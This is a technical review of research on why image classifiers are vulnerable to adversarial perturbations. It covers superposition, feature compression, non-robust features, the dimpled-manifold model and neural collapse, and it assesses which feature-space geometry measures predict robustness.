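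Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on a larger toy model in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their networks had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such a network learns to represent more features when each is rarely active, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often features were active. Across 30 networks, vulnerability to a one-step attack rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs, so that each feature overlapped with only one other.

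Adversarial training also reduced superposition. The adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension, and the average overlap between features was about half that of the standard networks. But they were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so robustness doesn't depend only on the amount of overlap.

The evidence for real networks is less direct because nobody knows all their features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of learned components. The autoencoders should do worse when more features overlap, and they rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18s more accurately than those of less robust ones. This is only suggestive evidence that the more robust networks' features overlap less, because activations that vary in fewer directions might also be easier to rebuild,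 regardless of overlap.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task where they could recompute the true class after every attack. Each input held separate amounts of evidence for k classes, the right answer was the class with the largest total, and a linear network passed the input through m dimensions. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the true class. When m equaled k, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. When they kept m fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily.

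These two results are better evidence than the first reported result, that PGD perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the theoretically optimal ones. In a linear network, the optimal perturbation is the gradient of the logit gap, so PGD should follow it whether or not any features overlap.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the last one. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. To test whether the classes' weight vectors predict such side effects, they compared the perturbation's first-order effect on each logit with w_c · (w_t − w_s), where s is the original class, t the target and c any other class. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20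 units and 0.34 with 100.

A high correlation is easy to get in two dimensions, where an attack that closes the logit gap can change the features in few other ways. The figure of 0.16 is more relevant to ordinary networks, which usually have hundreds of feature dimensions for ten classes. But strong regularisation can restore the high correlation. In transformers without a narrow layer, increasing the penalty on large weights reduced the number of principal components that held 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

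Overlap between class vectors can't be the general cause, because attacks also made features jump to other clusters in Su and colleagues' collapsed networks. With neural collapse to a perfect simplex, w_c · (w_t − w_s) is zero for every third class c, so this overlap would cause no side effects. Any interference responsible for the jump must therefore occur among the features of earlier layers.

Interference in earlier layers would explain several of the observed movements. An attack would activate many weak, unrelated features at once, as the larger number of active components in attacked ResNet18s suggests. Errors could also build up from layer to layer, because each layer passes its unwanted activations to the next. Superposition alone can't be used to predict whether the feature vector gets shorter, because that depends on which features overlap.

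This explanation makes the distinctive prediction that an attack made for one network should transfer to another, meaning that it fools both, when the two arrange their features similarly. When Stevinson and colleagues trained toy networks on inputs whose parts varied independently, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strongly correlated inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. A similar comparison between image classifiers would need a way to measure the overlaps in their earlier layers.

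### Too few directions

Another explanation starts with the information a network discards. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) pointed out that a digit classifier reduces 784 pixel values to ten outputs. Every classifier has to reduce its input to a class, so the reduction can't be the whole problem. A network's vulnerability also depends on which differences between inputs remain after the reduction.

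Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, calculated how much robustness a network can lose in this way. They consider d random points in d dimensions, each with its own class and with coordinates drawn from a standard Gaussian. Any two points are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point stays correct under any perturbation shorter than half that distance, or about 0.7√d.

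Suppose a linear network gives each point a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for all the others. The weight vector of a class must be at right angles to the other d − 1 points, which leaves a single direction. Each point is about √d long, but its component in that direction is typically about 1, however large d is. An attacker only has to cancel this component and add a similarly small one for another class. The network's robustness is therefore about 1/√d of the best possible, which would be about 1/55 for an image with 3,072 values.

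A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Suppose the points are (10, 0) and (5, 1), and a network without biases scores each as just described. The gap between its scores is 0.1 times the first coordinate minus 1.5 times the second. This gap depends mostly on the second coordinate, although the points differ mostly in the first. The network's boundary is 0.67 from (10, 0), whereas the nearest-point classifier's boundary is 2.55 away. The ratio of these distances, 0.26, is also the cosine of the angle between the direction in which the score gap changes fastest and the line joining the two points.

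Gao and colleagues get this √d by comparing two classifiers under attack. The √d that separates attacks from random noise comes from Fawzi (2015), who compared the two kinds of perturbation on the same linear classifier in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. The nearest-point classifier also withstands much longer random perturbations than adversarial ones, so a gap between noise and attacks doesn't by itself mean that a network is unusually fragile.

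The proof depends on strong assumptions. Ordinary training doesn't force the wrong classes' scores to be exactly 0, and photographs are not random points. Gao and colleagues extend the result to two classes with exponentially many points, and to networks with several linear layers. For nonlinear networks, they get the same scaling by assuming that the gradients and the difference between two classes are independent random vectors. The scaling follows mostly from that assumption, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular.

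They also argue more generally that, along a straight line from one image to another of a different class, the logit gap changes at a rate equal to the length of its gradient times cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the line. For an attacker who follows the gradient, cos θ is always 1. If the gradient's length stays about the same, the attacker can produce the same change over a distance of about the line's length multiplied by the average of cos θ along it.

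The theory fitted small trained networks well. For linear networks with 12 inputs, it predicted that an attack would need, on average, a perturbation 0.33 times as large as the best classifier could withstand, and the measured cosine was 0.36. For a ReLU network with 17 inputs, the cosine and the relative size of the attack were both about 0.15.

The tests on real images covered only nine pictures. Gao and colleagues turned five handwritten sevens into ones by erasing part of the upper stroke. They also paired four photographs of English springers with the closest photographs of Afghan hounds. For each pair, they expressed the attack's length as a fraction of half the distance between the two images:

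| Image | Predicted fraction | Fraction the attack needed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, no. 1 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Seven, no. 2 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Seven, no. 3 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Seven, no. 4 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Seven, no. 5 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Springer, no. 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Springer, no. 2 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Springer, no. 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Springer, no. 4 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Most of the predictions are close, but they don't test compression specifically. Each one is the change in the logit gap from the first image to the second, divided by the gradient's length at the first image. This linear estimate, much like DeepFool's, would be roughly right for any network with a steady gradient, whatever the reason for the gradient's direction. For the dogs, the cosines were mostly below 0.01 and kept changing sign, so the line from one photograph to another was almost unrelated to the direction the network used.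 This is unsurprising when two dogs differ in pose and background. The photograph with the nearest pixels is also a poor stand-in for what the best possible classifier would consider.

Compression partly predicts where features end up. In a locally linear network, an attacker can give an image the same two logits as an image of another class by adding only the part of the difference between the images that lies along the two logits' gradients. This fits the finding that attacked features can match the wrong class in the few directions the last layer uses while keeping information about the original image in other directions. Compression doesn't predict how far features move in those other directions, or why the gap between clean and attacked activations grows with depth.

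Compression and superposition often go together, since fitting many classes into few dimensions forces their vectors to overlap. Stevinson and colleagues point out that two final layers can have the same number of dimensions but very different overlaps. If compression were the whole cause of the vulnerability, attacks on both should need about the same perturbation budget. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey and colleagues (2026) found that the weaknesses created by structured compression remain under adversarial training and contribute to universal perturbations, which fool a network on many different images.

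### Directions that classify also mislead

If networks rely on few directions, those directions should matter both for classifying images and for attacking them. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) showed that the same directions matter for both. They located points on the decision boundary around each class, averaged the boundary's curvature over many images and extracted the most strongly curved directions in pixel space.

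Moving along one of these directions had nearly the same effect on every image. In a CIFAR-10 network, adding a faint diamond-striped pattern to almost any picture raised its score for "frog". Subtracting the pattern often did the same, perhaps because a network has to recognise both dark animals on light backgrounds and light animals on dark ones. The curve of score against pattern strength kept its shape from image to image and mostly shifted up or down, so the pattern's effect on the score was largely independent of the rest of the picture.

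Jetley and colleagues then projected the images onto some of these directions and discarded the rest. Keeping relatively few strongly curved directions preserved most of the network's accuracy on both training and test images. The flattest directions were nearly useless for classification. Adversarial perturbations were concentrated in the same useful directions. When the researchers confined DeepFool to different subspaces, it found small perturbations only in those important for classification.

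Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because even a linear classifier is easiest to attack along the direction it uses to classify. It is more informative that the directions are few, that many images share them, and that they work on new images, because this means the network hasn't merely memorised quirks of its training set.

Removing the directions therefore also makes the network less accurate. Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again before giving them to AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. This cut the success rate of existing DeepFool perturbations from 100% to 42%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 58% to 48%. Making the perturbations ten times longer raised their success rate to 88%, though they were still only about 1.5% as long as the images.

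A year later, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) proposed a reason networks learn such directions. Training rewards the use of any pattern that predicts the class, including patterns that a small change to the input can reverse. In this account, these "non-robust features" really do help predict the class, as ears and wheels do, but people don't use them.

The main evidence comes from a training experiment. In a two-class version, researchers train a network on images of cats and guacamole, then use it to turn every image into an adversarial example of the other class. They train a second network only on the altered images, with the labels the first network now gives them, so pictures that look like cats are labelled "guacamole" and pictures that look like guacamole are labelled "cat". The second network still classifies many ordinary test images correctly. If the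 perturbations were only meaningless noise, it should have learned nothing useful from them.

If this account is right, attacked features should move towards the wrong class because the perturbation supplies real evidence for it, which agrees with cluster leaping. The account fits the earlier layers less well, since Gebhart and colleagues found that the connections an attack added there matched no particular class. It also doesn't explain why some predictive patterns are fragile. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that this depends on the network, since the same feature could be robust in one arrangement and fragile in another where it overlaps with other features. Their attacks on toy models also succeeded without giving the wrong class the most evidence, so a network can misclassify an input that still favours the right class.

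Gao and colleagues object that fragile patterns may be parts of robust ones. In their two-dimensional example, the second coordinate alone would be a non-robust feature, but it is also part of the full difference between the points. Removing it from the data would discard useful information, whereas a network that used both coordinates would be harder to attack. They also cite later experiments in which networks trained on supposedly robust features remained highly vulnerable to stronger attacks.

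### A boundary that clings to the images

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, attribute this sensitivity to the position of the decision boundary. Natural images occupy a low-dimensional surface in pixel space, called the image manifold, which may have 10 to 100 times fewer dimensions than pixel space itself. The training images all lie on this surface, so the boundary's position away from it doesn't affect the loss.

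In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. First, the decision boundary quickly moves close to the whole image manifold. Then it slowly develops shallow dimples, bending just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. Steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold make this easier, because the boundary then needs to bend only slightly to put each image on the correct side.

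In a simple model, an image has position s along the manifold and height h above it, and the logit gap between cat and guacamole is s + 10h. Cats lie at s = 1 and guacamole at s = −1, both at h = 0, so the network classifies them correctly. An attacker who moves a cat along the manifold has to move it a distance of 1 to close this gap. Moving it straight down closes the gap after only 0.1, without changing s, the only coordinate that distinguishes cats from guacamole.

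This explains why perturbations look like noise instead of the target class. It also predicts how adversarial training should change them. Once the dimples are deep enough, crossing the boundary perpendicular to the manifold takes a larger perturbation, so the best attack moves partly along the manifold and its perturbation begins to resemble the target class. But the model describes the boundary in pixel space and gives little information about where features go after they cross it. Under this model, they could join the wrong cluster or end up somewhere else.

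Shamir and colleagues also reinterpret the experiment with mislabelled images. In their account, the first attack moves all the cats slightly below the manifold and all the guacamole slightly above it. A second boundary that first follows these shifted images and then bends to fit the new labels ends up almost where the first one was. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* offers another reading, in which the perturbations activate overlapping combinations of useful features. The experiment doesn't help much in choosing between the three accounts, because each can explain it.

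A better test is to look for vulnerability in directions that contain no information about the class. Shamir and colleagues trained a small network on points in a flat plane within a three-dimensional space. The third coordinate was the same for every training point, so it couldn't help predict the class. The learned boundary still lay close to the plane, bending above and below it, so a small move off the plane could change the predicted class. Non-robust features can't explain vulnerability in that direction.

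Real images seem to be different. Jetley and colleagues projected natural images onto the attack directions and found that networks still classified them well. If attacks on image networks moved only perpendicular to the manifold, these projections should have lost what distinguishes the classes. The result doesn't fully rule out perpendicular attacks, because the study combined directions from many images, and on a curved manifold a direction that is perpendicular at one image may run along the surface at another. Repeating the test separately around each image would come closer to settling the question. The dimpled-manifold model also implies that a step off the manifold should move the features much farther than an equally long step along it, which researchers could measure directly.

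### How much does high dimension explain?

All these accounts depend on many dimensions to make small changes powerful. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of dimension by itself in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They trained 192 networks on three sets of photographs and generated pictures, each at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so the number of values per image grew 39-fold while the content stayed the same. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

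For the most robust network at each resolution, this figure fell steeply. The fall is partly a matter of arithmetic, though, because the measure divides the perturbation's squared length by the number of values. A perturbation of constant Euclidean length would produce a 39-fold fall on its own. Converting the results back to lengths, with pixel values between 0 and 1, gives a different picture:

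| Task | Fall in mean squared change | Length at 64 pixels | Length at 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 15-fold | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Which AI generator made the image | 23-fold | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The images become about 6.25 times longer as vectors. The perturbations would have grown by the same factor if the larger networks had needed the same visible change as the smaller ones, and would have stayed the same length if robustness followed the 1/√d rule. They grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7, which is closer to the 1/√d rule's prediction of no growth but doesn't match it.

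Higher resolution also adds fine detail, and dimension alone can't explain some results. For an undefended ResNet50 that identified AI generators, the mean squared change fell 132-fold at higher resolution, so the perturbation became shorter even in absolute terms. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger when a task depends on weak cues. The traces a generator leaves in an image are probably weak cues, and shrinking the image removes many of them. This agrees with the non-robust-features account, in which a network becomes easier to attack when it can use fragile but predictive detail.

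The results for the CLIP-based classifiers show how misleading the per-pixel measure can be. CLIP resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels before processing it, but the mean squared change on the food images still fell almost 7-fold as the original images grew from 64 to 400 pixels. A larger original image lets an attacker create finer patterns, up to CLIP's own resolution, and spread the same perturbation over more values.

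Proofs that high dimension makes adversarial examples inevitable don't settle the question either, because many assume that each class is spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume each class occupies and found that it shrank at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grew. With their measured values, one well-known lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example was negative and therefore uninformative.

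High dimension can also produce adversarial examples without moving the features far. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that they can arise in systems whose Jacobian isn't large. In such a system, a small perturbation moves the features only slightly, so it crosses the boundary only if the image was already close to it in feature space. The features of ordinary networks move much further. PGD turned the feature vectors of Ganeshan and colleagues' ResNet-152 by more than 50° on average, which is more than high dimension alone requires.

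One way to separate the effects of dimension and detail would be to enlarge the 64-pixel images to 400 pixels by interpolation and train new networks on them. The enlarged images would have as many values as the real 400-pixel versions but no more detail than the 64-pixel originals. If the new networks were as easy to fool as those trained on the real 400-pixel versions, the number of dimensions would be responsible. If they were harder to fool, the fine detail would account for the difference.

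## Does feature-space geometry tell how robust a network is?

Feature-space geometry only partly indicates how robust a network is. Whether an attack succeeds depends on how far an image's features are from the decision boundary and how far small pixel changes move them. Many geometric measures describe only where the features of clean images lie. Measures of movement are more informative, but some published comparisons used attacks of unequal strength, which makes geometry seem less closely related to accuracy than it is.

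### Robust networks with and without neural collapse

Neural collapse doesn't make a network robust. In the collapsed standard networks of Su and colleagues, attacked features still leapt between clusters.

Adversarial training changes this. Su and colleagues trained the same architectures on attacked images for 400 epochs, until the networks classified every training image correctly with and without an attack. The class means of the clean features formed a simplex, as did those of the attacked features, and the angle between matching means shrank towards zero, so the two simplexes coincided. Attacked features scattered more widely around the means than clean ones, but the nearest mean was still that of the correct class.

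One might conclude that a robust network needs a simplex that attacks leave in place. TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, is a counterexample. Its loss for an image x of class y is

L = CE(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x), f(x′))

where f gives the class probabilities and CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities for the clean image differ from those for the attacked image x′, and is zero if they are identical. The attack chooses x′ to make this difference large. Su and colleagues set β to 6 and trained until both terms were close to zero. The class means did not approach a simplex, and the measures of collapse stayed about ten times as far from their ideal values as under ordinary adversarial training. TRADES networks are robust too, so robustness doesn't require a simplex.

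Networks whose features cluster more tightly on test images can be less robust. Su and colleagues found that features cluster even less tightly on these images in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones, although the adversarially trained networks are far more robust.

Measurements from early layers can be misleading in a similar way. Assigning attacked images to the nearest class mean in an early layer worked better in the standard networks than in the adversarially trained ones. The two results aren't directly comparable, because each network faced attacks designed against it. But judging robustness by this measure alone would favor the standard networks, which PGD defeats completely.

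### A smaller simplex

Cao, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Prevalence of simplex compression in adversarial deep neural networks*, found that adversarial training also shrinks the simplex, and shrinks it more when the perturbation budget is larger. They observed this across many models and datasets and developed a theory to explain it.

More robust networks can have classes closer together because the distance between classes matters only relative to how far an attack moves the features. Suppose ten class means form a regular simplex, each 1 from their common centre. The boundary between two classes is then 0.75 from either mean, and an attack that moves features 0.8 straight towards it succeeds. If training halves the simplex's size and the attack now moves features only 0.1, it fails even though the boundary is 0.37 away.

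If the last layer's weights stay the same, a smaller simplex also produces smaller gaps between logits and therefore lower confidence. Robust networks do tend to be less confident. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that robust networks' confidence on correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images is usually 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for many standard networks.

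The digit networks of Ismalej and colleagues fit this pattern. At a budget of 16/255, the median distance between two clean images was 31.0 in the standard networks and 23.1 in those trained on the longest perturbations. The median also includes pairs from the same class, so it doesn't measure the simplex directly. But normalised displacement is relative to this median, so compression partly hides the benefit of adversarial training.

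### The most robust stage of training

Neural collapse appears late in training, when adversarially trained networks are often less robust than they were earlier. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Its accuracy on attacked test images peaked at epoch 108 and then fell, while its accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. Researchers call this robust overfitting.

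Wei and colleagues split each logit into contributions from individual features to find out what had changed. A feature's contribution is its activation times its weight for the class. They averaged these contributions over each class's attacked test images to get an attribution vector for that class. A high cosine similarity between two classes' vectors means that the network relies on largely the same features for both.

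Suppose wheels, a rounded roof and a cargo bed contribute (2, 1, 0) to the score for cars and (2, 0, 1) to the score for trucks. The cosine between these vectors is 0.8. If the network stops using wheels, the vectors become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the cosine falls to 0.

The network's use of features shared between classes grew until it was most robust, then declined. Wei and colleagues suggest that wheels, for example, help the network tell a car from a frog but also raise the score for "truck", which the training loss penalises. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by replacing such features with details that belong to only one class. Those details work on the training images but leave less evidence for recognising new images under attack. Training with softer labels, which give similar classes some of the probability, preserved the shared features and reduced the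 overfitting.

In a perfect simplex, every pair of classes is equally far apart, so cars are no closer to trucks than to frogs. A very regular arrangement may therefore conflict with the shared features that accompany robustness. This is a conjecture, because Wei and colleagues didn't measure collapse. It is consistent with theoretical work showing that collapse can coexist with poor performance on new data when the signal is weak. *CÆNL* (2026) cites this work and builds a training method on neural collapse.

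### What a recorded attack adds

The course of an attack might reveal more about robustness than its final result. To test this, Durgule trained three versions of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 grayscale images of clothing. One version learned only from clean images. For the other two, half of the training loss came from images attacked with 20 steps of PGD, at a budget of 0.1 or 0.2 of the pixel range.

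| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks at ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Attacks at ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The recordings track the loss and the pixel gradients, not the feature vectors, so they can't show whether feature paths differ between robust and fragile networks.

During the attack, the standard network's loss rose steeply, while the losses of the two adversarially trained networks rose slowly and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this small difference with the gap of 60 percentage points between the two networks' accuracies at ε = 0.2 and concludes that loss curves don't reliably indicate robustness. But the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so we should expect the curves to be similar. The study also recorded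 attacks at ε = 0.2, and their loss curves would be a fairer test.

The abstract describes gradient alignment, too, as similar in the two networks, but early in the attack it was much lower in the network trained at ε = 0.2. That network withstood larger attacks, so a steady attack direction isn't a sign of robustness.

The number of steps to failure separated the networks most clearly. The standard network usually failed at the first step. Failures of the network trained at ε = 0.1 were spread over many steps, and the network trained at ε = 0.2 still classified many images correctly after the last step.

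This success is partly built into the measure, because the share of initially correct images that survive every step is the network's accuracy on those images under that attack. Failure times add information only about the images that don't survive. Dividing accuracy at ε = 0.1 by clean accuracy suggests that about 85% and 89% of the initially correct images survived in the two adversarially trained networks, so only about 15% and 11% had a failure time.

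### When accuracy and displacement disagree

Ismalej and colleagues measured features and reported that ranking the same defences by accuracy and by geometry can give opposite orders. Their 48 digit networks each had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and were each trained on only 1,000 images. Three had standard training, and the other 45 covered three attacks, five budgets and three random seeds.

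All three attacks take a single step. FGSM, introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, steps along the sign of the gradient. The other two, labelled L2 and L∞, step along the gradient itself and differ only in how they set the step length.

When each network faced the attack used in its own training, the L∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy. Yet their features moved the farthest and kept the fewest of their original neighbours:

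| Budget | Normalised displacement | Neighbour recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.095 | 0.77 |
| 16/255 | 0.153 | 0.55 |
| 32/255 | 0.233 | 0.30 |

The FGSM-trained networks had the smallest displacement and the highest recovery, with the L2-trained ones in between.

These two rankings come from different tests, however. The accuracy ranking uses each network's own attack, whereas the displacement and recovery figures are averages over all three attacks. The full results at 16/255 show how much this matters. Each entry is the loss of accuracy, as a fraction of all images:

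| Training | Under FGSM | Under L2 | Under L∞ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.597 | 0.464 | 0.127 | 0.396 |
| FGSM | 0.186 | 0.239 | 0.041 | 0.155 |
| L2 | 0.231 | 0.220 | 0.050 | 0.167 |
| L∞ | 0.378 | 0.320 | 0.089 | 0.262 |

When all three defences faced the same attack, the L∞-trained networks lost the most accuracy, whichever attack it was. They lost the least when each defence faced its own attack, at 0.089 compared with 0.186 and 0.220 for the other two. Average accuracy loss ranks the defences in the same order as displacement does.

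The disagreement about L∞ training also disappears when both measures use each network's own attack. The normalised displacement in the original feature space was then 0.072 for the L∞-trained networks and 0.145 for the FGSM-trained ones. Ismalej and colleagues note that accuracy under a common attack agrees with the geometry, and that attacks with the same nominal budget can differ in difficulty.

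The L∞ attack is easy to withstand because its perturbations are only about a quarter as long as those of FGSM. At a budget of 16/255, the L∞ perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 0.32, compared with 0.76 for the L2 attack at the corresponding L2 budget. Since the two attacks' perturbations point in almost the same direction, L∞ training is much like L2 training with less than half the budget.

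Comparing perturbations of similar length confirms this. One level down, the L2-trained networks lost 0.112 of their accuracy to perturbations of length 0.38. The L∞-trained networks lost 0.089 to perturbations of length 0.32, and this slightly smaller loss is about what we would expect from the shorter perturbations.

The displacement and recovery figures in the first table also come from a three-dimensional M-PHATE layout, which exaggerates the loss of neighbours. In the original 64 dimensions at 16/255, recovery was 0.99 for FGSM-trained networks and 1.00 for L∞-trained ones, each tested against the attack it was trained on. These values are so close to the maximum that recovery is of little use for comparing defences.

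The ranking also holds in the original features, though, so it isn't an artefact of the layout. There, the squared maximum mean discrepancy under the FGSM attack was 0.0096 for standard training, 0.0057 for L∞ training, 0.0044 for L2 training and 0.0032 for FGSM training. Accuracy losses follow the same order.

Accuracy and displacement still don't improve in proportion. At 32/255, L∞ training reduced the displacement caused by FGSM by 28%, from 0.414 to 0.300, but reduced the loss of accuracy by only 16%, from 0.856 to 0.721. A defence improves accuracy only when it keeps an image on the right side of the boundary. For example, if an image's features start 1.4 from the boundary and a defence shortens their move towards it from 3 to 2, displacement falls by a third but the network still misclassifies the image.

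Displacement separated defended networks from undefended ones. It was never larger in the adversarially trained networks than in the standard ones across the 45 combinations of defence, attack and budget. It is not yet known whether this holds for larger networks and for PGD. One-step attacks can miss adversarial examples that PGD would find, and training against one-step attacks can be unstable with large budgets.

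### A path stretched by the edge of the space

Path length can be misleading for purely numerical reasons. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Curvature Under Attack in hZACH-ViT*, found an example in small vision transformers for medical images. Some of these networks replace the usual linear last layer with one that predicts the class whose prototype point is nearest in the Poincaré ball, a curved space whose edge is infinitely far away.

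In a ball of radius 1, the distance between points u and v is

d = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / [(1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)])

The denominator shrinks towards zero near the edge, so small moves there count as long distances. At radius 0.95, turning a vector by 1° without changing its length moves it a distance of 0.34. A computer can't represent points arbitrarily close to the edge, so the software pulls any point beyond a radius of 1 − 10⁻⁷ back to that radius (clipping). There, the same turn covers a distance of about 24, and a 10° turn covers only about 29.

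Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero first set the curvature, c, to 1. Between 40% and 47% of the clean images then had clipped features, meaning that lengthening their feature vectors had almost no effect on the scores. Networks retrained with c = 0.1 had no clipped features. The next table gives the average length of a ten-step PGD path, adjusted for the space's overall scale, and the success rate of a stronger set of attacks. PGD and the stronger attacks both use a pixel budget of 4/255.

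| Images | Path length, c = 1 | Path length, c = 0.1 | Attack success, c = 1 | Attack success, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 206 | 58 | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Skin | 200 | 41 | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| Organs | 215 | 58 | 89.7% | 99.3% |

The paths were also less direct with c = 1. The distance between a path's end points averaged 12% of its length, compared with 16% to 21% for c = 0.1.

The paths became much shorter on all three datasets, but attack success rose by less than one percentage point on the two datasets other than the organ images. The results therefore don't consistently link long, winding paths to networks that are harder to attack. The networks with c = 1 were also worse at classifying clean images. On the organ images, their macro F1 score, which gives every class equal weight, was 0.41, compared with 0.50 after retraining.

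Two controls narrow down the explanation. On a sphere, changing the curvature only rescales distances, and retraining spherical networks with the lower curvature raised attack success by at most 1.5 points. The researchers also attached each kind of last layer to the same fixed feature map, taken from a network with a linear last layer. In this test, the Poincaré version was not the hardest to attack, although some runs had as few as three usable images. So the result depends on both the curved space and how the features adapt to it during training.

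Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero trained separate networks for each curvature, so they don't claim that clipping alone caused the difference in attack success. Clipping's effect on the path measure is easier to see. Researchers comparing paths in a curved space should therefore report how many points are at the numerical limit and check whether the result holds when the curvature changes.

### Distance to the boundary within one network

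A simpler measure, the logit margin, works well for comparing how easily images can be attacked within a single robust network. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. The margin is the gap between the two highest logits, and computing it requires no attack. If the classes' weight vectors are equally far apart, as in a simplex, the margin is proportional to the distance to the nearest boundary in feature space.

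The logit margin can be a reliable guide to robustness only if it ranks images in the same order as their distances to the decision boundary in pixel space. Ngnawé and colleagues call this property margin consistency. They proved that it is necessary and sufficient for every perturbation budget to have a logit-margin threshold that perfectly separates vulnerable images from robust ones.

Images can be in a different order of distance from the boundary in feature space than in pixel space, because the same amount of pixel change can move one image's features farther than another's. Suppose two images are 2 and 1 units from the boundary in feature space. If each unit of pixel change moves both images' features 10 units towards the boundary, the images are 0.2 and 0.1 units from it in pixel space, and the order is the same. But if the first image's features move 40 units instead, its distance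 in pixel space is only 0.05, and the order reverses.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They estimated each test image's distance to the boundary with an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. To check these estimates, they compared accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with the share of correctly classified images estimated to be farther than 8/255 from the boundary. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

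In most of the networks, images' distances to the decision boundary in pixel space and in feature space were strongly related. The highest rank correlation was 0.86, meaning that about 93% of image pairs had the same order by both distances. The correlation was much weaker in two CIFAR-10 networks, both trained with methods designed to enlarge the distance in pixel space. A network can therefore be robust even if the two distances order images differently.

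The logit margin can't rank different networks, because rescaling a network's logits changes every margin without changing any predictions. It is also of little use in a standard network, where nearly every image is vulnerable. An attack can give a misclassified image a large margin, so the margin can be used to find fragile clean images but not adversarial examples.

### Comparing networks in pixel space

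A measure that follows robustness across different networks comes from pixel space instead. Salvatore and colleagues studied the region of all possible images, including noise, that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled it by starting from random noise and changing the pixels to raise the probability of the class. To estimate how many dimensions the region occupies, they used the participation ratio

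(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along their D principal components. If all the variances are equal, the ratio is D. If one is much larger than the rest, it is close to 1.

For a standard wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small perturbation may be enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, those with a higher ratio had lower accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

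Part of that trend may come from the fixed confidence threshold. Robust networks seldom reach 90% confidence even on ordinary test images, so in their case the threshold selects extreme inputs. Setting the threshold relative to each network's typical confidence would show how much this matters.

Measures of how far an attack moves the features track robustness across networks better than other feature-space measures. A researcher using them should apply perturbations of equal measured length to every network, measure this movement in the original feature space, and compare the results with accuracy under the same attack. Tight clusters, steady gradients and long paths are unreliable signs of robustness. None of these studies tested whether a dip in the feature norm, or close alignment with the weight-difference direction, distinguishes robust networks from fragile ones.
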